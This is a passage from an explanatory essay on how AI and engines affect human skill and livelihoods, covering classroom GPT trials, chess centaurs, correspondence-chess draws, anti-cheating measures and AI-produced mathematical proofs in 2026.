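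Each of the four sessions lasted 90 minutes. A teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat program that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

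The table adds each program's estimated effect to the average score of the pupils without AI, using figures from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| Help during practice | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base as well | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor as well | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with GPT Base did 48 per cent better in practice than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent worse in the exam. The loss was 5.4 points, an effect size of about −0.2, which is slightly larger than the gain Hembree and Dessart found when pupils who had used calculators were tested without them. Pupils with GPT Tutor did far better in practice than those without AI and about the same in the exam, so the hints prevented the harm but did not measurably improve learning.

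Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils were using GPT Base as a crutch and not thinking the problems through. The program's mistakes did not seem to explain the poor exam results. When the researchers repeatedly sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51 per cent of the time, but pupils did not do noticeably worse in the exam on the types of problem where it had made more mistakes in its reasoning. Pupils with GPT Base did not believe that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly believed that they had done better in the exam.

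The experiment covered four short sessions, and its exams came minutes after the practice. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county over two and a half years as more of them began using AI for homework. Within six months of starting to use AI, pupils' homework scores rose by 18 per cent and their time per assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent. About four-fifths of the AI users finished their homework so fast, and with such good marks, that they were probably having AI do it. AI users who spent as long on homework as other pupils scored about as well as non-users in the exams.

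The pupils in this study chose whether to use AI, so something else might have made them both start using it and stop studying. However, their scores had closely followed those of non-users until the month they started, and a fall of 20 per cent was extremely rare among non-users. The weakest data are the start dates, which pupils reported from memory. The effect on entrance exams was smaller than some press coverage suggested. The losses of 18 and 24 per cent apply to pupils who had used AI for at least two years, while the average loss for all users in June 2025 was about 7 per cent.

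Evidence from ALEKS, an American learning program, supports the same explanation. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to the graph problems. In a related placement test, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised. Their odds of answering a word problem correctly in the supervised test fell by 25 per cent, though the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 44 per cent. Fifth-graders, who are less likely to use AI on their own, showed no change in study time.

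### A trial that is easy to misread

In October 2026, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reported one of the largest randomised trials of AI in a university. The University of Maryland wanted evidence before offering an AI study assistant to all 40,000 of its students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses, which had 2,379 students in total. Where instructors in both groups taught the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it, and their recorded participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

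It would be natural to add this to the evidence that AI help harms learning, but hardly anyone used the assistant. Only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40 per cent of those had a single session, as Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out. If the whole effect came from the students who used it, their own grades must have fallen by:

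0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

That would take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom, often after one conversation, which is not believable. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings also held for students who had access but never used it.

Perhaps the assistant's presence changed how instructors taught, or led students to think they could safely skip the course pages. The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance. Each group had only 15 instructors, who awarded the grades themselves, so a few strict markers could make a large difference. Students in both groups could also use ChatGPT whenever they liked. The trial is a good reason not to expect much from simply switching on an AI tool, but it provides very little evidence about how using one affects a student's knowledge.

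Liu and colleagues also found that about 74 per cent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 per cent were for practice or test preparation, and 0.7 per cent were for feedback on the student's own work. At the end of the term, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer.

Other trials have had better results. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and their students did better in supervised exams. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI, then tested them a week later without it. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write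 for them.

Research on AI in schools is much less settled than research on calculators. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counted 52 studies that could establish cause and effect, up from 20 eight months earlier. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) reports that one prominent meta-analysis, which had found very large benefits, received 400,000 views before it was retracted.

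### Why it matters who chooses the method

If a shop cuts a price by 20 per cent and then raises the new price by 20 per cent, the item ends up 4 per cent cheaper. To work this out with a calculator, a pupil still has to see that the second change applies to a smaller amount, and so multiply 0.8 by 1.2 to get 0.96. A pupil who thinks the two changes cancel out will never do that multiplication, so the calculator cannot correct the mistake. A pupil with a chatbot can paste in the problem and copy down the answer without noticing that there was anything to understand.

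Calculators therefore left pupils with most of what a mathematics lesson was trying to teach. Pupils still had to interpret the problem and choose the operations, and they got more practice at both because each problem took less time. A chatbot can do those steps too. The mistakes GPT Base made in the Turkish experiment show how much of the work pupils had handed to it. Errors of reasoning appeared in 42 per cent of its answers, while only 8 per cent had sound reasoning but faulty arithmetic. A calculator does only the arithmetic, so any errors of reasoning would have been the pupils' own.

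The exception in the calculator research fits this explanation. American children learn to multiply and divide larger numbers on paper in about fourth grade. In those lessons the calculator did what pupils were supposed to be learning to do, and they learned less. In later grades arithmetic was only a step towards something else. Hembree and Dessart's data cannot confirm that this is why fourth grade differed. If it is, the loss from GPT Base is a more general case of the same problem, since a chatbot can do what pupils are supposed to be learning in nearly every grade and subject.

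Supervision could also explain some of the difference. Teachers controlled the calculators in most of the trials, whereas the Chinese pupils used AI at home. But it cannot explain the Turkish results, because those pupils practised in class with a teacher present. GPT Tutor used the same model under the same supervision and did almost no harm, which suggests that the harm depended on whether the program gave pupils the solution.

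People can also lose skills they already have. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly when it failed. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in patients or workload may account for part of the fall.

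Losing a skill does not always matter. Hardly anyone regrets being unable to work out a square root by hand, since calculators are cheap and almost never wrong. People usually argue that we should keep the ability to choose a method so that we can check what AI produces. That argument was strong when GPT-4 got half of a school's practice problems wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such problems, so pupils have less reason to check the answers and more reason to copy them. Schools could respond to the calculator by spending more time on problem solving, but it is much harder to say what they should turn to when a machine can do that too.

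## Chess after machines became stronger than people

Chess players have lived with machines better than they are for longer than people in most professions. A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. Since about the mid-2000s, the best engines have been stronger than every human player. Chess provides clearer evidence than painting or music because every game has a result and every serious player has a rating.

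Writers have used chess to argue that people and machines work best as partners, and also that people will still have a role however good machines become. The first claim needs evidence that a person can still improve an engine's moves, and the second needs evidence that audiences will pay to watch people play without an engine.

### Deep Blue and the amateurs of 2005

In 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue by 4 points to 2, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. IBM then doubled the computer's processing power, and Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, according to *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010).

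The match made headlines around the world, but six games were too few to show that computers had become stronger than people. *Escaping checkmate* (Edmonds, 2018) recounts that IBM had refused to let Kasparov see the machine's earlier games, and that he lost the second game from a position in which he could have forced a draw. In 2003 Kasparov tied two matches against commercial programs. A few years later, a $50 program on a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters, the players who hold the game's highest title.

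In León, Spain, in 1998, Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each used a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they tied 3–3. Kasparov was better at calculating short sequences of moves, and the computers removed that advantage.

A team of people and computers became known as a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament in which anyone could use any combination of people and computers. Centaurs beat even the strongest engines playing alone, including Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament using three computers, in a field that included several groups of grandmasters with good hardware.

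Their ratings, about 1,700 and 1,400, show how surprising this was. The Elo system, which most chess federations use, turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, meaning the average number of points per game. If D is the gap, then:

expected score of the weaker player = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

A gap of 200 points gives the weaker player an expected score of 0.24, and a gap of 400 gives 0.09. A strong grandmaster is rated about 2,500, which is 800 points above the better of the two amateurs. For that gap the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or about 0.01, so without computers Cramton could have expected about one point from a hundred games.

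Kasparov attributed the result to the amateurs' better process. They knew how to direct their computers to look deeply into the positions that mattered, which made up for knowing much less about chess. One tournament is weak evidence for such a general lesson, especially since many of the grandmasters had little practice at this kind of chess.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tracks 112 players across three kinds of tournament: ordinary ones, centaur ones, in which players could consult an engine, and ones in which people chose and adjusted an engine but left the moves to it. A rating 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points in ordinary games but made almost no difference in centaur games. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this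 skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to playing well without one.

People could still improve an engine's moves, but those who did it best were often not the best chess players. A grandmaster who expected to keep an advantage by working with the engine might well have lost it to a lower-rated player with more patience for software. The study's 112 players were mostly ordinary club players, with an average rating a little above 1,800, so the study is weaker evidence about the very best players.

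### How the human contribution shrank

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess in his book *Average Is Over* (2013) as a model of how people might work with intelligent machines. He also raised the possibility that the human partner would soon become unnecessary, and by November of that year he thought it might be happening. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the blog he co-writes, lists four ways in which a person could still help an engine:

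- by steering its search towards promising moves
- by noticing where two engines disagreed and making both look again
- by deciding how long to spend on each move
- by setting a trap in the opening for an opponent's program

Most of these get harder as engines improve. Knowing that one program misjudges blocked positions and another is weak in endgames helps a person decide which to trust, but only until both programs handle both kinds of position well. Disagreements between engines remained informative for longer, though people had to search deeper to find serious ones.

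Whether people added anything to an engine's play also depended on the time allowed. Around 2008 the best centaurs were stronger than engines at ninety minutes a game. Members of a computer chess forum whom Cowen cites later thought that people no longer added anything at that speed, although they still did at a day a move. Cowen compared this to a person who helps a program read medical scans for thirteen years, takes longer each year to find an improvement, and eventually adds nothing.

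The centaurs' advantage was hard to measure even in their best years. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from the big freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines playing alone. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 best performances when he counted how often their moves matched those of Stockfish, a newer and stronger engine. They did slightly worse than the engines when he measured how bad their mistakes were. Both tests used Stockfish as the standard, so a good move that it failed to recognise would have counted against the team that played it.

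The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allowed a direct comparison of centaurs and engines. Thirty entrants played each other at ninety minutes a game for $20,000 in prizes, and before every round each could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play by itself. Nickel (2014), the tournament director, reported in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that after 18 of the 29 rounds centaurs led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, or 56 per cent of the points.

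Part of that lead was luck, because centaurs had the white pieces, and so the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so an even split of colours would have given them about 54 per cent. That score corresponds to an advantage of about 30 rating points under the Elo formula, which a year of engine progress could easily remove. Against Cryptic, a private engine that ran on very powerful hardware, centaurs won four games, lost four and drew 22.

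A centaur, the English player Anson Williams, still won the tournament with a team of helpers, scoring 20.5 points from 29 games according to the final table in The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

By 2017 even this small advantage was hard to find. That year's Ultimate Challenge Tour offered the same prize money and attracted more players. Two participants, who post online as Ozymandias and Steamhammer, discussed the standings during the event in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. After 20 rounds two entrants using only engines, Zor and Soloman, had 11.5 points each, and the best centaurs had 11. Half a point in 20 games is not a meaningful difference, and the organisers' records sometimes mislabelled how entrants were playing. But if people had still been adding much, the centaurs should have been clearly ahead.

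It may seem odd that a person who sometimes sees something the engine has missed could fail to improve the team. Suppose a player overrules the engine ten times and is right three times. Each good correction gains a tenth of a point on average, and each bad one costs a tenth. The total is:

3 × 0.1 − 7 × 0.1 = −0.4

The player found three better moves, but the team would still have done better without the player's help. To be useful, a person has to know when the engine is wrong, which gets harder as its mistakes become rarer and subtler.

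*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) simulated human-machine teams by pairing Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves, with the engine Leela. The pair could have played much better than either alone if something had always picked the better of their two suggestions. A chess expert could identify only a small share of the cases where Maia's move was better. A neural network with no chess expertise, trained by trial and error, did better. So even if human-like ideas can still improve an engine's play, machines may be better than people at choosing when to use them.

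In its review of recent chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) notes that a machine can improve a person's performance without the person improving the machine's. For example, a club player using a phone's chess engine plays much better than they would alone, but no better than the engine would by itself. People who write about human-machine partnership often overlook this distinction.

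### Correspondence chess and the disappearance of wins

Correspondence chess is where people would be most likely to still add something to engine play, because players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines, and the best players spend months on their games.

In correspondence chess, people still added something to the engines' play for a long time after engines became stronger. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, he defeated the reigning Russian champion with a new opening move that he had thought of before the tournament and checked with a computer. Both people and engines had overlooked the move because it seemed to lose a piece, and its strength became clear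 only several moves later.

Edwards says that newer engines, which use neural networks to evaluate positions, have made such wins very rare. He took the world title with just two wins, one of them due to his opponent's clerical error. In another game in the final, he tried to exploit the one weakness he thought engines still had: planning over dozens of moves when the pawns are locked. He spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance one pawn, and believed he could force the next advance too. But a game is a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, and his plan would have taken longer.

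The 33rd final ended in August 2025 after nearly three years. It had 17 players and 136 games, of which 126 were draws. The other ten counted as wins only because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the tournament, according to Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. So all 120 games among the other sixteen players were draws, and ten people shared the title.

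The federation could find only 15 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final. By August 2026 they had finished 54 per cent of their games, and all of those games were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

These results do not quite prove that people add nothing. Most experts think that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so a player who improved slightly on the engine's moves in every game might still draw them all. However, a player cannot earn a title or a living from improvements that never change the result of a game.

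The ICCF is looking for ways to produce winners again. About 98 per cent of games in many of its tournaments now end in draws, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025). A tournament that began in November 2025 was to test a system that gives 5 points for a win and 2 each for an even draw, but splits a draw 3–1 if one player finishes with more material. Another event makes players start from unbalanced openings, as organisers of engine tournaments do. In *ICCF tries to value draws* (Jefk and Williamson, 2025), Williamson, who is playing in that event, welcomes the prospect of fewer draws.

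People still enter correspondence chess tournaments. *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026* (Frerichs, 2026) records 221 players in the first stage of the 2026 world championship, up from 180 the year before, and 841 new titles awarded by the federation in fourteen months. Players may enjoy investigating positions with an engine even if they can no longer improve much on what it finds. Nearly all of them play as a hobby, so losing the human advantage did not cost them their income.

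### Why people still watch people

The gap between people and engines has kept growing. In 2018, Edmonds put the ratings of the best human players at a little over 2,800 and Stockfish's at around 3,400. With that 600-point gap, the human champion could expect to score about 0.03 points a game against Stockfish. Engine rating lists now put Stockfish above 3,600, roughly 800 points ahead of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human. His expected score would be about 0.01, the same as Cramton's would be if he played a grandmaster unaided. Engines are rated mostly on games against each other, so the comparison with human ratings is approximate, but no plausible correction would bring Carlsen close to Stockfish.

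More people play chess than ever, as Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. After Deep Blue, some people had predicted that the public would lose interest. Chess.com, the largest playing site, passed 200 million registered members in 2025, though many of those accounts must be inactive or duplicates. Much of the growth came after 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home and Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy. The growth is good evidence that engines did not end public interest in chess, but these other causes make it poor evidence that engines made the game popular.

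Engines have made chess much easier to watch. Most spectators cannot tell who is winning a game between grandmasters, so broadcasters now show an engine's evaluation beside the board, like a scoreboard. Steinar Gunderson, a Norwegian programmer whose website provided this analysis for Carlsen's games, told Wilkenfeld in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, "Without the computer analysis, the drama wouldn't be there in the same way." Viewers can see at once that a player has blundered, then wait to see whether the opponent notices. Engines therefore complement human players by making their games more valuable to spectators, which the camera never did for painters.

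Engines also play each other in public almost continuously, and anyone can watch for free. They play far better than any grandmaster and have some devoted fans, but most spectators still choose human games, and sponsors put their money into human events. This makes chess one of the best tests of whether people value work because a human does it.

Spectators want a contest between people, with nerves and rivalries, but that preference covers only part of what chess players used to do. Until the 1990s, long games often stopped for the night, and a player's assistants would stay up analysing the unfinished position. Organisers ended these overnight breaks because an engine could supply the answer immediately, and the public did not demand that the analysis come from a person. Most trades differ from competitive chess in that customers want the finished product and do not watch anyone make it.

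### What professionals do now

Professionals now prepare largely by working with engines. Top players keep several running around the clock, choose which positions the engines examine, and compare the results. In elite games, the first fifteen moves or more may come straight from this preparation.

Players then have to remember their preparation. The British grandmaster Jonathan Speelman considers this one of the main difficulties, since they have no help at the board. An engine may correctly evaluate a sharp position as winning, but that is not much use if the opponent plays an unexpected move and the player cannot work out the reply. In *Hand versus chip*, Speelman (2025) says that Carlsen therefore often aims just for a playable position, one he can fight from without much preparation.

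Some players try to surprise their opponents. Engines mostly agree on the best move, so the opponent has probably studied it. These players look further down the engine's list for a slightly worse move that the opponent may have skipped. If it works, they can follow computer analysis from memory while the opponent has to think alone with the clock running. To choose such a move, they have to guess what a particular person has studied and will find uncomfortable. Kasparov calls human chess "a form of psychological warfare" in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*.

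Players mostly redirected their own work within the same job, though not all of them liked the change. Judit Polgár, the strongest female player in history, told Wilkenfeld that she had struggled because she was a creative player and the computer often showed that her creative ideas were not good. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave warned that players who get used to reading computer analysis may find their brains do not switch on during a game. The Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base had much the same trouble in their exam.

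Many people feared that all this preparation would lead to endless draws at the top. In 2018 all twelve regular games of the world championship match between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana were drawn, which had never happened before. The Spectator calculates that fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches had a winner. But the next two championships, in 2023 and 2024, produced 11 decisive games out of 28. Gukesh Dommaraju won the second of them at the age of 18 when Ding Liren, the defending champion, blundered in a drawn endgame in the last game, a mistake that a chess engine on a phone could have avoided. Correspondence finalists with engines produced no decisive games out of 120, so human mistakes seem to be the reason ordinary games still have winners.

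Some organisers have changed the game to make memorised openings useless. Bobby Fischer, the world champion of the early 1970s, proposed shuffling the pieces behind the pawns before each game. The two bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours (4 × 4 ways), the queen can go on any of the six squares left and the knights on any two of the remaining five (10 ways), and the king goes between the rooks. This gives:

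16 × 6 × 10 = 960 starting positions

Chess960 shuffles the back-rank pieces into one of 960 starting positions. Nobody can memorise openings for all of them, so players have to think for themselves from the first move. Since 2024, Magnus Carlsen and the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner have promoted the game as Freestyle Chess. The name is confusing because computer help defined the earlier freestyle tournaments, and Freestyle Chess forbids it. Engines still play the game far better than people do.

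Faster games have a similar effect, because players have less time to find the right answer to a surprise. ChessBase (2026) expects hundreds of players at the World Rapid and Blitz Championships in Istanbul at the end of December. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) has also given faster chess a bigger role in choosing the world champion. FIDE (2026) announced that the top two players in a new tour combining several speeds of play will qualify for the 2028 Candidates Tournament, which picks the challenger for the title.

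### Keeping engines out

Human chess now depends on forbidding players to get help from a machine during the game, a rule that had hardly any practical importance before the 1990s. Organisers ban phones from the playing hall, scan players with metal detectors and often delay broadcasts so that an accomplice cannot send moves in time. In 2015 officials at a tournament in Dubai found a phone hidden in a toilet cubicle that the Georgian champion, Gaioz Nigalidze, had been visiting. He received a three-year ban.

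Analysts also check for cheating by comparing a player's moves with an engine's choices to see whether they match more often than expected for the player's rating. Regan, who measured the freestyle teams, has done much of this statistical work for FIDE. The method is good at catching people who copy move after move but much worse at catching a strong player who gets help once or twice. Carlsen has said that this much help would make him almost unbeatable.

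Rare cheating is hard to detect, so it is also hard to disprove. In 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St Louis after losing to the American teenager Hans Niemann, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted that he had cheated in some online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person, and nobody found evidence that he had cheated in St Louis. Niemann sued, and the parties settled in 2023.

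Policing the use of engines to cheat has created some new work for arbiters, statisticians and the staff who close cheaters' accounts on chess sites. Enforcement is practical at a tournament because the players are in one room and everyone there wants the rule enforced. An illustrator whose competitors use image generators cannot count on similar enforcement, because only illustrators care about a rule against them and clients lose nothing when someone breaks it.

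### Who makes a living from chess

Very few people make a good living by playing chess. At the 2025 World Cup, one of FIDE's biggest tournaments, 206 players competed for $2 million. The winner received $120,000. The 78 players who lost in the first round got $3,500 each, and the 64 who lost in the second got $7,000. So more than two-thirds of the players earned $7,000 or less, at an event most professionals cannot qualify for. The total prize money would have paid 40 people a salary of $50,000 for one year.

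The best players earn much more. By Chess.com's count, Gukesh won about $1.6 million in prize money in 2024, mostly from the title match, and Carlsen, who ranked third, won about $630,000. The title match had a prize fund of $2.5 million. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, worth about $7 million in 2024, so the recent fund is not evidence that the boom has made champions richer. Prize funds depend heavily on which sponsor or host city happens to be interested.

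More recently, chess players have been able to earn money from online audiences without being the best at the game. Levy Rozman, an American who is not a grandmaster, explains games to beginners on YouTube, where he has more than six million subscribers. His job combines teaching and entertainment, and an engine makes it easier by supplying the correct moves. But the superstar effect applies here as in recorded music, since one popular explainer can serve every beginner who speaks English.

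Most other professionals probably rely on teaching, though nobody publishes a reliable count of chess coaches or their pay. Engines took over part of the job, because a child can now find a strong opponent and see where a game went wrong without a coach. Kasparov thinks this is why countries with few trainers can now produce prodigies, but his example was the young Carlsen, whom he was coaching at the time. Pupils may still want someone to explain why a mistake was tempting and what to practise, though AI tutors are starting to do some of that.

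Chess is therefore strong evidence that a human occupation can survive machines that are better at it. It is much weaker evidence that many people could make a living from similar occupations, because chess never employed many people. A later section covers the wider question of whether competition and performance could provide work for many people.

### What players have learned from machines

Most players first benefited from chess computers by using them as practice partners. Because the machines did not reach everyone at the same time, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) could compare players who had access with those who did not. Access improved players' results, mainly by replacing human training partners, who were scarce. But computers do not make the mistakes that people make, so players who trained against them did not learn to exploit those mistakes.

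In 2020 Anthony Strittmatter, Uwe Sunde and Dainis Zegners compared 1.6 million moves from professional games played between 1890 and 2014 with an engine's choices. The quality of play rose throughout the period, with an especially steep rise in the 1990s, when powerful engines spread to home computers. Databases of past games and the internet spread at about the same time, so the improvement cannot be attributed to engines alone.

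Machines overtook people more abruptly in Go, an ancient Chinese board game in which players place stones to surround territory, than in chess. Go engines remained much weaker than professionals for nearly two decades after Deep Blue. Then, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In the second game, it played a move that commentators mistook for a beginner's blunder but that proved to be brilliant.

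Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared this with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human decisions barely changed for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also began trying new moves more often, and these new moves were better than those they had tried before.

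Memorisation accounts for part of the improvement. A professional who learns the opening a program rates highest will score well when a similar program evaluates the moves. But the researchers estimated that only about 40 per cent of the gain came from moves players could have copied from AI, and the rest came from moves that differed from the program's choices. After seeing that some of their traditional rules were wrong, players seem to have become more willing to question others.

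Stronger machines improved play but did not make every player happier. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019 at 36, saying that even if he became the best human player, there would be an entity that could not be defeated. He later said that his whole world had collapsed when he lost to a machine. He had thought of Go as an art, and a machine that found better moves by calculation spoiled that idea for him. Other professionals of his generation kept competing, and younger ones have never known the game without superhuman programs.

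An engine usually shows players the right move and leaves them to work out the reason. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the reasons from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that influenced its choice of plan. They kept only the patterns that another program could learn from examples and that did not show up clearly when AlphaZero processed human games. Then they picked positions that illustrated each one.

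Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others that illustrated the same ideas, and finally tried a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first. Some of AlphaZero's plans, such as giving up material for an advantage that appeared only much later, broke principles that strong players learn early. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. Nobody has yet shown that these lessons help a grandmaster win more games.

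## Mathematicians after AI began proving major theorems

Mathematicians handed their arithmetic to machines decades ago but kept the main part of their job, finding proofs. A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that a statement holds in every case. A computer could test the first trillion cases of a claim about whole numbers, but the next one might fail, so somebody still had to find an argument that covered them all.

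In 2026 AI systems found proofs for some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Machines can now do both the work mathematicians had given up to them and the work they had kept. This makes mathematics the closest case so far to general AI, though only within one field.

### What AI proved in 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof that a fluid at rest can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

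On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of blowup with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's because the fluid breaks down through its own motion alone. Buckmaster and Alpöge, with Matei Coiculescu, also proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. They used AI heavily for both proofs.

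On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628, which is 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of one million. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that as recently as July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s.

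Four days later, OpenAI settled what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of bread and cake a bakery can make with a given amount of flour and oven time. The older efficient methods needed more arithmetic steps when the numbers had more digits. OpenAI's new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning its number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are, and grows no faster than a fixed power of them.

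The other result disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The limits in a linear programme define a many-sided shape, and the widely used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that getting from any corner to any other never takes more edges than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube, for example, has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5 per cent. Mathematicians then asked whether some looser limit would hold, such as the square or cube of the number of faces. OpenAI's proof shows that no fixed power of the number of faces is enough.

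These are only the best-known results. In October OpenAI had released 377 others. One concerns how many colours a plane needs so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey had shown that four are too few, using a network of 1,581 points, and OpenAI showed that five are too few as well. The AI found an entirely different approach, although the computer scientist Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, assumed at first that it had searched for a larger network. Its approach counts against the idea that these systems succeed only by searching faster than people.

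### Who did what in the Navier–Stokes proof

People chose the problem, but the choice took little mathematical judgement because the Clay Institute had published its list of Millennium problems twenty-six years earlier. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that on 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the problems on that list. They had a new model that was doing unusually well in tests, so they tried it on all the open Millennium problems and some others.

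The researchers ran the model as many agents, which could run programs, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that a flow can break down when a force acts on it. The researchers gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so they did not have to guess the answer.

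The researchers steered the agents more once results came in. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and found a blowup without an outside force, more than two months before Buckmaster and his colleagues released theirs. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged each group to try a different approach, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful findings for the others.

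The agents worked out the method. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, spinning faster as it shrinks. The quantities that describe its motion become enormous but nearly cancel, leaving a smooth outside force. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 700 years to read them nonstop, so nobody can have followed the agents' reasoning in detail as it happened.

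Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The check shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't cover the proof written for people. According to a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the written proof and the Lean proof do not match. A mathematician who wants to know why the fluid blows up therefore still has to check the written argument separately.

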